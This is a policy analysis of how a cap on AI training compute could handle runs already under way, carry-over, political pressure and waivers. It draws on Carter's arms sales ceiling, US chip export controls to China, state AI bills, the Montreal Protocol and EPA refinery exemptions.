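A cap may take effect while a developer is halfway through a run that was legal when it began. Making the developer stop seems harsh, but if the rule exempts every run begun before the deadline, developers can avoid the cap by starting in time. A company with 100,000 chips could begin on the last day, continue for 289 days and finish with a legal model trained on 10²⁷ FLOP. It could even start a run just to qualify for the exemption and decide later what to train, unless inspectors had a record of the original plan.

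Exempting only the compute that a developer has used by the deadline would be safer. A developer that began a run of 10²⁷ FLOP when the government gave 60 days' notice would have done about a fifth of the training by the deadline. It could keep and use the partly trained model, which would be weaker than planned. It would lose some of its investment, but less than if the regulator made it delete everything. Even this rule rewards developers who start quickly and have many chips.

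Carter's treatment of unsigned offers suggests a way to honour older commitments without exempting them. A regulator with an aggregate ceiling could let a developer finish an existing run but count all of its compute against the new allowance. The developer would then have less compute for later projects, and the total would stay the same. This isn't possible under a per-run cap, because it doesn't limit total compute across runs.

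Article 111 of the EU's AI Act gave companies that had put general-purpose models on the market before August 2, 2025 until August 2, 2027 to comply. This temporary exemption makes sense for duties that a company can still carry out after training, such as writing documentation or evaluating a model. High-risk AI systems already in use when their rules begin to apply get more lasting protection. Those rules generally reach an older system only if somebody significantly changes its design, although systems meant for public authorities also have a final deadline.

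Neither approach transfers easily to a cap. A company can document an old model two years late, but it can't reduce the compute already used to train it. If an old model loses its protection when the developer changes it significantly, the regulator has to define a significant change. The agreement by Scher and colleagues does this with a numerical limit on further training, which is easier to apply than a judgement about design.

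Article 111 gives extra time to models that reach the market before a set date, so a developer could qualify by releasing a model slightly earlier. Under a cap, release date would be a poor test for exemption, since it would encourage companies to publish unfinished models and might exclude a finished model that a cautious developer was still testing. A test based on the compute used by a certain date is harder to verify but gives nobody a reason to release early.

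### Yearly licences for long projects

American controls on foreign chip plants in China are an example of yearly permission applied to work that lasts much longer. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan all run plants there that depend on American equipment. The companies had standing authorisations to import it, but in 2025 Washington announced that it would withdraw these at the end of the year. It then granted the companies yearly licences for 2026. The Commerce Department said it intended to license what former holders needed to run their existing plants, but not to expand or upgrade them.

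A yearly licence lets the government reconsider its decision regularly, which is valuable when technology and politics change quickly. It also lets officials keep a plant running without allowing it to improve. However, the companies have to make investments that take many years to pay off while holding permission for only one year. The yearly expiry could also lead them to stockpile imported spare parts while a licence is valid.

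It would be reasonable to license AI data centres one year at a time, but yearly licences make less sense for training runs. If a developer began a 289-day run in July, its licence would expire at the end of the year with more than a third of the work left. The regulator would then have to stop an expensive project or renew the licence, and it would probably renew. It would be better to approve the whole run at the start, with a maximum amount of compute and a final date, and keep the power to stop it if inspectors find something dangerous.

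### Longer periods and carry-over

The F-15 sale would have fit more easily under a two-year ceiling, so officials would have had less reason to split it. The full $2.5 billion was 29 percent of the ceiling for fiscal 1978, but it would have been only 15 percent of the combined ceilings for 1978 and 1979.

The drawback of a long-term limit is that officials can use up most of it early and promise to be strict later. They may have left by the time anyone can show that the limit was broken. A four-year ceiling that began with a presidency would let one president make the sales and leave the cuts to the next. Yearly reports would help, but less than a yearly limit that stops further sales.

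Carry-over rules are a compromise between the two. They can let people save an unused allowance or borrow from a future one. Officials borrowed when they split the F-15 sale, with no fixed limit on how much they could postpone. If Carter had capped borrowing at 5 percent of a year's ceiling, they could have moved about $428 million out of fiscal 1978, less than half of what they moved for Saudi Arabia alone.

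For compute, saving allowances is more dangerous than borrowing them. Suppose a developer has an allowance of 10²⁶ FLOP a year and carries all of the first year's allowance over. It can then use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the second year. If efficiency has tripled by then, this will do as much as 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have done in the first year. Using each allowance in its own year would have done only as much as 4 × 10²⁶ first-year FLOP (1 × 10²⁶ in the first year and 3 × 10²⁶ in the second).

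A regulator could correct for this by cutting saved compute by two-thirds each year. The developer would then have about 1.33 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the second year, equivalent to 4 × 10²⁶ in the first. Letting unused allowances expire would be simpler and probably safer, since nobody knows the true rate of progress.

If unused allowance expires, developers may train models they don't need to avoid losing it, much as Carter's officials timed sales to reach the ceiling. That waste seems more acceptable than letting a company save its allowance for several years and then train a single very large model. If a regulator allows saving, it needs a separate per-run cap that saved compute cannot raise.

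Borrowing looks safer by the same arithmetic, because it moves compute to a time when it achieves less, but it lets the developer train a larger model now in exchange for training less later. Training less later does not help if the model turns out to be dangerous, and the developer won't have to do it if the government drops the limit first. A small borrowing margin could cover a run that slightly exceeds its estimate, provided the regulator automatically deducts the excess from the next year's allowance and publishes the amount.

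## Commercial and political pressure on limits

People who want to exceed a limit usually have respectable reasons. For example, a manufacturer may be losing sales to foreign competitors, an ally may feel threatened, or a war may make a recent rule seem naive.

These pressures lead to different requests. A company that is losing sales wants a lasting change, so it asks for a higher limit or a narrower definition of what counts. If a rival has not joined, officials ask for permission to match what the rival offers. Allies ask to be put on the exempt list or, failing that, for an exception for one sale. A crisis leads to urgent waivers, and the old rule may be hard to restore afterwards.

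Steady lobbying helped weaken the US limit on single commercial arms sales. In *U.S. Arms Transfer Policy*, Pearson (1980) writes that manufacturers argued that inflation had made the limit unworkable and that the most lethal weapons were not always the most expensive. Congress raised the limit from $25 million to $35 million and then to $100 million, all within about four years. Inflation could justify only a small part of that increase. Manufacturers also pressed the government to move items from the State Department's control list to the Commerce Department's, where licences were easier to get.

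### Suppliers who would not join

Carter knew that American restraint alone could achieve little. Vice President Walter Mondale raised the subject with European governments in January 1977, months before the directive. France, Britain and West Germany said they would wait for the Soviet Union to act. Langvandslien suspects that they set this condition because they expected that the superpowers would never agree.

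The Europeans had more to lose than the Americans. France exported 41 percent of the arms it produced and Britain 35 percent, while most large American manufacturers earned only about 12 percent of their revenue from exports. Many European countries had a single producer for each type of weapon, so a fall in exports could leave them unable to make some types at all. They could not expect to make up the lost sales by selling to the United States, which exported $6.7 billion of arms in 1978 and imported $111 million.

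Carter's exemption for NATO made this worse. European governments feared that American companies would sell more in Europe if the ceiling limited their sales elsewhere, so the exemption, which was meant to reassure allies, gave them a reason not to join. Langvandslien thinks the United States would have had to buy more European weapons to win them over, and he finds no sign that it seriously considered this.

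Talks with the Soviet Union began in December 1977 and went better at first. By July 1978 the two sides had agreed to discuss which countries should be eligible to buy arms, which types and quantities to restrict, and where to try restraint first. The Americans proposed Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, where neither country dominated the market. The Soviets wanted to add East Asia and West Asia, which the Americans took to include China, South Korea and Iran.

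Carter was about to establish full diplomatic relations with China, and the Shah's government in Iran was close to collapse. On Brzezinski's advice, he told his delegation to walk out if the Soviets brought up these regions. The next round, in Mexico City in December 1978, ended in deadlock, and the talks never resumed. Worsening US-Soviet relations would probably have ended them eventually, but Langvandslien blames the timing on quarrels within Carter's administration.

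Only weeks earlier, in the statement archived by The American Presidency Project, Carter had made the fiscal 1980 ceiling depend on "concrete progress" by other suppliers. He could carry out this threat, which was meant to give him leverage, only by abandoning his own policy. Suppliers who were winning customers from the United States had little reason to help him keep it.

| Arms exports to developing countries | 1977 | 1981 | Change |
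| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $5.4 billion | $3.6 billion | − $1.8 billion |
| France | $1.3 billion | $2.7 billion | + $1.4 billion |
| Britain | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion | + $0.7 billion |

France and Britain together gained $2.1 billion, more than the United States lost. These totals don't prove that the two countries took the sales Carter refused, since demand was also growing. The evidence is better for Latin America, where American restraint was most consistent and countries turned to European suppliers.

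Foreign suppliers could also help officials stay under the arms sales ceiling. In 1978 Iran ordered $2 billion of warships from West Germany and the Netherlands, and the United States sold the weapons for them for $350 million. The cost of the ships did not count toward the ceiling, even though they would carry American weapons.

### Allies and crises

When the Shah fell in January 1979, the United States lost a customer that had bought about $2.4 billion of arms in fiscal 1977. Carter did not lower the ceiling on arms sales to match, and officials used the freed amount for new sales to North Yemen, Morocco and Oman and larger ones to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Israel. A limit on a total can therefore loosen without anyone granting an exception. An aggregate ceiling on compute would loosen in the same way if a large developer went out of business and the regulator let others use its share.

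Taiwan's supporters in Washington secured the exception for an export fighter. Carter's directive forbade companies to develop advanced weapons solely for export, and in 1978 he had also refused to sell Taiwan the F-4 fighter, partly to protect his opening to China. But in January 1980 he let General Dynamics and Northrop compete to build an export fighter, the FX, and a few months later he let them discuss it with Taiwan.

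Langvandslien finds no change in the military balance that would explain this. He thinks pressure from Taiwan's supporters in Congress and the approaching presidential election were likelier causes. The FX was not ready when Carter left office, so the exception did not immediately give any country a new weapon. But it encouraged two large companies to invest in an aircraft whose costs they could recover only through exports, which gave them a strong interest in looser rules.

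The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 did more damage to the policy of restraint. Carter had earlier refused to sell Pakistan 110 A-7 fighter-bombers because they would have brought a new level of capability to the region. After the invasion, he offered Pakistan an arms package. There was still a risk of an arms race with India, but Washington was now more concerned about the Soviet army on Pakistan's border. In August 1980, Carter also agreed to arm Somalia in return for access to military bases. Langvandslien concludes that by then the policy existed in name only, except in Latin America.

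### The end of the ceiling

Accounts differ on when Carter gave up the arms sales ceiling. The reference site American Foreign Relations dates the decision to 1979, while Langvandslien dates it to 1980. Pearson, writing in December 1980, says only that the 1980 ceiling was not reduced. Government arms sales rose by more than $3 billion between fiscal 1979 and fiscal 1980, so the ceiling had stopped working well before Reagan formally replaced the directive.

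Secretary of State Vance blamed the lack of international restraint. This was true, but also convenient, because it put the fault abroad. Langvandslien thinks the administration's habit of postponing sales probably mattered more, because it eventually left officials too little room to respond to new requests. The ceiling held for two years, but the methods officials used to keep it intact made it unusable in the third.

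Carter also left his successor deals with Saudi Arabia, Somalia and Morocco that were negotiated but unsigned. The backlog of weapons the United States had sold but not delivered grew from $27 billion to $43.5 billion during his presidency.

In a directive of July 8, 1981, Reagan called arms transfers an "indispensable component" of foreign policy (Reagan Library, 1981). Officials would judge every request case by case. Reagan said he would still consider proposals for joint restraint, but that the Soviet Union and most other suppliers had shown little or no interest and the United States would not hold back alone. Sales rose from $8.2 billion in fiscal 1981 to $20.9 billion in fiscal 1982, according to American Foreign Relations. The new policy can't explain all of this increase, because much of it may have come from a single $8.5 billion package for Saudi Arabia.

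### What restraint achieved

The policy did have some effect. Langvandslien reports that American arms exports, adjusted for inflation, fell from $9.9 billion in 1977 to $8.9 billion in 1978 and $7.7 billion in 1979. These figures probably count deliveries rather than new agreements, which could explain why GAO found that sales reached a record in 1978. If so, part of the fall in exports reflects orders from before Carter's presidency.

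Carter also refused some sales that a less committed president would probably have approved. He turned down Iran's request for 250 F-18L fighters and South Korea's for F-16s. In the Korean case he sided with the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency against Brzezinski, Vance and the defence secretary.

The White House claimed to have rejected 614 requests from more than 60 countries, worth about $1 billion, in Carter's first 15 months. That is an average of $1.6 million each, and the sale of AWACS aircraft to Iran was worth more than all of them together. The total is also hard to reconcile with the refusal of the F-18Ls, which alone would probably have cost more than $1 billion. Most of the records are classified, so nobody outside the government can check the claim.

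Sales to Latin America fell from $174 million in fiscal 1975 to about $33 million in 1979 and again in 1980, a deep cut for the region but less than 2 percent of the ceiling. Langvandslien's main conclusion is that Carter applied the policy firmly to countries of little strategic importance and rarely to the others. A compute cap that followed this pattern would stop universities and small companies, while the leading developers, whose models the cap is mainly meant to limit, would receive waivers.

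### Nvidia's H20 and H200

American limits on selling AI chips to China are the closest current test of how commercial and political pressure affects compute caps. The limits restrict China's access to compute, but China is developing its own chips, and Nvidia loses billions of dollars in sales when Washington enforces the limits strictly.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
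| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip designed for China |
| July and August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20, and Nvidia agrees to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales |
| December 8, 2025 | President Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the stronger H200, with a 25 percent payment to the government |
| January 15, 2026 | The Commerce Department begins case-by-case review of H200 exports |
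| August 2026 | Chinese companies receive their first H200 deliveries |
| November 17, 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the licensed chips to China |

Within eight months of restricting the H20, Washington agreed to let China buy a considerably better chip, the H200. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters story, attributes the decision to a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang argued that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Opponents of Carter's ceiling had similarly argued that it would help European arms makers.

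The details are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had previously presumed that it would deny such applications. Under the new rule it considers an application on its merits if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips.
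- The Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test the shipment.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of those to customers in the United States.

The last condition caps Nvidia's total sales of a product to China at half its US sales, so the cap rises with US sales and sets no fixed limit on how much compute China can buy. If ten Chinese companies each bought 100,000 H200s, Nvidia would need to have sold two million in the United States.

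Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the government collects the payment as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for required testing. This gives the government a financial reason to approve exports that it restricts on security grounds. If the 25 percent applied to the full price, $2.4 billion of sales would bring in about $600 million. A compute regulator that charged for waivers would have the same conflict of interest unless the money went to a recipient with no influence over its decisions.

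Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the change in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, saying that export controls should evolve with technology and that the sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

Few H200s reached China at first. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July 2026 as negligible, although more buyers had licences. By then Beijing was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese companies had received about 10,000 each.

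Running at 40 percent of their rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 10,000 of these chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 600,000 in Hong Kong were connected in one place, they could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about seven weeks. Beijing's import policy was therefore keeping far more compute out of mainland China than Washington's volume limit was.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason for stopping. Huang had left the company the week before.

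These events count against Huang's argument. Even when Washington allowed the sales, Beijing held back most of the chips to encourage its own industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said China had placed few orders, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. However, years of American restrictions may have convinced Beijing that it could not rely on Nvidia, so allowing sales earlier might have turned out differently.

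Washington has since tightened its controls elsewhere. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule announced on November 16 requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could rent them from data centres. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. In the same week Trump suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Delaying sales in this way may preserve an American lead, but it would not work for a compute cap, which has to keep everybody below a certain level however far ahead the leader is.

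### Lobbying over threshold laws

Lobbying has also changed American legislation with compute thresholds. California's Senate Bill 1047 originally created a new state agency and let the state seek penalties for poor safety practices before any harm occurred. In August 2024, after objections from AI companies including Anthropic, legislators removed the agency and narrowed that power. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, objecting in his veto message that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed the milder Senate Bill 53.

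The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

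The main threshold in these bills stayed at 10²⁶ operations, but lobbying weakened the requirements for developers who exceeded it. A compute cap leaves less room for this kind of compromise, so companies would probably focus on raising the cap, widening the exemptions or making waivers easier to get.

The threshold is already in dispute in Washington. In October, David Sacks attacked a bill for its 10²⁵ threshold and said Anthropic had written it. He thinks some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to companies at the true frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Companies might accept a stricter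 federal rule in exchange for escaping several state ones.

### Company pledges and the call to slow down

Companies can also set their own limits, but they face the same competitors and can change those limits. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Yet by September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up.

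Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes an outline for legislation that Amodei published on November 30. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model, and the government could block models that failed independent safety tests. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

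The waiting period would slow development, but a developer could still build a model of any size if it passed the tests and waited long enough. This is easier for a company to accept than a cap, and it might give safety researchers useful time. It would provide less protection than a cap if a model became dangerous during training, before anybody could test the finished version.

Amodei still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But under such a promise, the company judges for itself whether it needs to stop, and it would also bear the cost of stopping. Critics quoted by Common Dreams think his proposals would not prevent the most dangerous advances.

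In November, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that the United States rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow measures to control or stifle it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. His Executive Order 14409 also rules out requiring companies to get a license before they release new models.

The midterm elections have made legislation more likely, but not easy. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a bill that could win that many votes might be too weak to be useful. He sees better prospects for narrower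 measures, including stronger controls on chip exports to China.

### A compute limit before Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would impose a temporary compute cap. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill came amid calls from industry and government for a pause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

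The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues allows limited further training of existing models above its cap, while the bill's pause would forbid even a small amount of fine-tuning. A company that found a security flaw in a model might be unable to fix it by retraining, so companies would probably soon request a safety exemption.

Political pressure could also affect when the pause ends. Companies would want the department to hire its staff and write its rules as fast as possible. Opponents of AI development could prolong the pause by delaying appointments or funding. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year, and companies would lobby over that too. A separate, permanent ban would cover superintelligence, which the bill defines partly as AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields.

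Both versions of the bill are still in committee. If Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027, they will lapse, though the sponsors can reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Democrats to make a pause on advanced AI a priority from the first day of the new Congress.

An American cap would not bind China, so it would face the objection that defeated Carter's policy. According to Langvandslien, announcing restraint first left Carter with less to offer in negotiations with rival suppliers, but they were unlikely to hold back unless the largest supplier did so first. Wiblin's proposal for tighter chip controls would avoid part of this problem, since he thinks the controls would strengthen the American position in any later treaty talks.

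The United States and China are at least talking about AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed in September to set up a channel for it. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He added that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries.

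None of the agreements reported from these meetings limits training compute. The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. A compute cap is unlikely to be on the agenda while Trump rejects all international regulation of AI.

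## Designing waivers so that the cap still binds

Drafters of a compute cap can decide in advance how to respond when companies and allies ask for exceptions. They can refuse all waivers, let an official judge each request, or attach a cost to every waiver. There are serious arguments for each option, and other limits show how two of them work in practice.

### The case for refusing all waivers

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains why officials who make the best decision each time can still end up with a bad result. Suppose everyone would be better off if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. If the government could convincingly promise never to build dams there, people would stay away. But they know that once the houses exist, it will make sense for the government to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government builds the dams.

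If a developer expects the regulator to be reluctant to waste money already spent on chips and staff, it has a reason to spend the money before applying for a waiver. Under a cap that nobody could waive, it would probably spend the money on something else.

Kydland and Prescott therefore prefer rules simple enough that everyone notices when officials depart from them. They also suggest making the rules slow to change, for instance by having new ones take effect only after two years. Even they would allow faster changes in emergencies.

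Arms control offers some evidence that limits without waivers can last. The Antiballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty each lasted about three decades, and neither had a clause that let a country break the limits temporarily. But a government that wanted more than a treaty allowed could legally get it only by giving notice and withdrawing, as the United States did from the first in 2002 and the second in 2019.

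### The case for discretion

Drafters cannot foresee every good reason to exceed a cap. In a pandemic, for example, researchers might need an unusually large biological model within weeks. A strict cap would block it, while an exemption written in advance might also admit projects that fit its wording but not its purpose. An official reviewing a waiver request can consider the applicant's safety record and whether a smaller model would do, and can refuse an application that seems suspicious even if it meets every formal condition. This flexibility matters more in AI than in most fields because the technology changes quickly.

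Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to a competent and honest official. An approval can be right on the facts of its case and still lead the next developer to expect one. Officials in the Carter administration had this problem when they treated earlier arms sales as precedents.

### The case for waivers with a cost

A third approach allows training above the cap but attaches a penalty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies this approach in trade agreements, most of which have an escape clause. A government that uses the clause can protect an industry for a time without breaking the agreement, but it must accept some penalty, such as lowering another trade barrier.

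In the model, two countries first agree on the penalty for using the escape clause and then trade with each other over many periods. In each period, each government faces an unpredictable amount of political pressure to protect its industries. It can keep to the agreement, use the escape clause and accept the penalty, or break the agreement and lose the benefits of future cooperation.

An invented example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose future cooperation is worth 10 to a government. The table shows the government's best choice for different penalties and different gains from ignoring the cap this year.

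| Penalty for using the clause | Gain of 3 | Gain of 7 | Gain of 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 5 | Complies | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 12 | Complies | Complies | Leaves the agreement |

The agreement survives with a penalty of 1, but it restrains hardly anything. A penalty of 12 looks strict until the first severe shock, when a country does better by leaving than by accepting the penalty. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that countries facing uncertain pressure at home should choose a moderate penalty. They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because governments know they won't be trapped.

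Trade data suggest that governments use an exception less when it is harder to invoke. They invoked the escape clause in the postwar trade agreement, GATT, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used its antidumping rules, an easier way to restrict imports, more than 2,000 times from 1970. Trade negotiators responded in the 1990s by banning one of the easier alternatives and making the escape clause less difficult to use. A compute regulator should expect the same behaviour. If a waiver is hard to get but an exemption for medical AI requires only a form, many developers will claim the medical exemption instead.

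It is less clear that the theory supports escape clauses in a compute agreement. Rosendorff and Milner think arms control treaties can work without them because the public and interest groups put less pressure on those treaties than on trade agreements. By that reasoning, a compute cap needs an escape clause, since the companies it restrains are among the richest in the world. But the theory also assumes that a country can break the limit for a while and then return to cooperation, and a finished training run is much harder to undo than a tariff.

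Applicants also know more about their own needs than the regulator does. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, examine trade agreements in which each government has private information about the political pressure it faces. Similarly, a regulator cannot easily tell whether a developer needs ten times the permitted compute or merely wants it. If getting a waiver requires giving something up, developers who don't want one very much are less likely to apply.

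### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. It damages the ozone layer, so members of the Montreal Protocol, the international treaty that protects it, agreed to phase it out. Canada has banned its manufacture, import and export since January 2005, according to the Government of Canada (2024), except for quarantine treatment, emergencies, non-pesticidal uses and "critical" uses. The exemption for critical uses works as follows:

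1. A government decides which domestic requests to put forward. Canada's Department of the Environment published the criteria and timetable that it would use.
2. Outside specialists examine each request and publish their assessment, as in the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).
3. The treaty's members jointly approve a number of tonnes for a particular use in a particular year.
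4. The country issues permits, then reports on how it applied the criteria and on its remaining stocks.

The decision for 2016, published by the Ozone Secretariat, approved precise amounts: 29.76 tonnes for young strawberry plants in Australia, 5.261 tonnes for those on Canada's Prince Edward Island and 231.54 tonnes for strawberry fields in the United States. When members later settled further exemptions for 2016 and 2017, they noted "significant reductions" in requests from many countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVII/3*.

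Canada's requests show how an exemption can end. When members approved its exemption for 2024, Canada promised to ask for less in 2025 and said it did not intend to apply for 2026. By the time members approved the 2025 amount, Canada had fully committed to not applying again.

The procedure probably helped, because growers had to justify their need repeatedly to people outside their own country. Better substitutes may have mattered more, though, because governments would have found it much harder to stop requesting exemptions without another way to kill the pests. Quarantine uses are also exempt from the phase-out, so the critical-use figures cover only part of the methyl bromide that countries use.

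Before authorising new production for critical uses, Canada takes existing stocks into account as far as it can. This practice would transfer well to AI, where a compute regulator could ask whether an applicant can adapt an existing model. If the cap exempts older models, as Scher and colleagues propose, there may be dozens to choose from.

### Small refineries

The US Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners and importers to supply a certain amount of biofuel, which they prove with tradable credits called Renewable Identification Numbers. The standard sets a minimum rather than a cap, but exemptions weaken it in a similar way, because the total falls unless others make up for the exempt refineries.

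The programme exempted all small refineries at first. EPA's *RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* explains that since the 2013 compliance year, each has had to petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) annually for an exemption and show "disproportionate economic hardship". EPA consults the Department of Energy and can excuse all or half of a refinery's obligation.

The table combines two rounds of EPA decisions from August and November 2025 (EPA, 2025) with two from August 2026 (EPA, 2026). It may omit other decisions for some of these years.

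| Compliance year | Petitions | Fully exempt | Half exempt | Denied or ineligible | Credits excused (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016–2018 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 60 |
| 2019 | 29 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 1,460 |
| 2020 | 30 | 7 | 17 | 6 | 770 |
| 2021 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 3 | 1,060 |
| 2022 | 26 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 830 |
| 2023 | 34 | 7 | 19 | 8 | 930 |
| 2024 | 38 | 6 | 22 | 10 | 1,130 |
| 2025 | 34 | 18 | 11 | 5 | 1,760 |
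| Total | 231 | 84 | 102 | 45 | 8,000 |

EPA approved 81 percent of these petitions at least in part. The hardship test has left much room for interpretation. According to GAO's *Renewable Fuel Standard* (2022), EPA had earlier based its decisions for 2019 to 2021 on the view that small refineries did not suffer disproportionately. But in August 2025, EPA approved all 29 of the 2019 petitions that it decided in that round. GAO also found that the two departments had no set procedures for making these decisions and no assurance that their information was valid.

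The decisions were often late as well. The law gives EPA 90 days, but Biofuels Digest's *GAO report finds EPA and DOE policies on small refinery exemptions* reports GAO's finding that more than half the petitions took over 200 days in five of the nine years it examined. A refinery that doesn't know whether it will be exempt can't plan its purchases, and its biofuel suppliers can't plan either.

Until 2020, every exemption reduced the amount of biofuel required. EPA then began to forecast exemptions from a three-year average and add the forecast to everyone else's obligations. For 2025 it expected to excuse 990 million credits but excused 1,760 million, according to an EPA announcement from August 2026. EPA blamed the difference of 770 million on a rise in exemption requests and changes in the refineries' finances.

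EPA has tried to recover some of the lost volume by raising later requirements. In September 2025 it proposed reassigning either all or half of the volumes it had exempted for 2023 to 2025. Farm Policy News' *EPA Proposes Biofuel Reallocation Options* describes the resulting fight between the oil industry and farmers, who sell the crops used to make biofuel. In March 2026 EPA settled on 70 percent. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to protect demand for biofuel but leave enough spare credits for the market to work smoothly.

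OPIS's *EPA Releases Full Guidance on Record High RVO for 2026, 2027* puts the reassigned amounts at 0.99 billion credits in 2026 and 1.04 billion in 2027. If those 2.03 billion credits are 70 percent of the total, about 0.87 billion were not reassigned. In October EPA proposed to reassign the further 770 million, according to Biomass Magazine's *EPA proposes 2 options for reallocating waived 2025 RFS blending obligations*. It might split them between 2026 and 2027 or put them all in 2027. Comments are due by December 4, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026).

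An offset is therefore much weaker if officials decide on it after granting the waivers. By then the exempted refineries have their relief, and their competitors, who never asked for the exemptions, have good reason to resist paying for it.

### Tariff exclusions

In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. Importers could ask the Commerce Department to exclude a product that American manufacturers did not make in sufficient quantity or quality, and those manufacturers could object.

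The objections gave officials information they might not have found themselves, since a steelmaker knows what it can produce. But a steelmaker also profits if its customer can't import. AI companies' objections to each other's waivers would be similarly useful and biased. A rival might know that a smaller model would do the job, or might claim so just to hold back a competitor.

In February 2025 President Trump tightened the steel and aluminum tariffs, in part by stopping the Commerce Department from accepting new exclusion requests. The main concern in escape-clause theory is that a limit may collapse if it allows no exceptions, but in this case the government kept the tariffs and closed off new exceptions.

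### Options for a compute cap

These regimes suggest several ways to restrain waivers, and a regulator could combine them.

| Feature | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offsets | Growth in the total | Other developers may have to cut back |
| Fees | Applications of little value | Rich companies can afford them |
| Expiry dates | Stockpiling of old approvals | Delays may force honest applicants to reapply |
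| Shrinking quotas | Waivers becoming permanent | Late applicants with good reasons may miss out |
| Outside technical review | Reliance on the applicant's own analysis | Few experts are independent of the industry |
| Published reasons | Favouritism and inconsistent decisions | Publication may reveal useful technical details |
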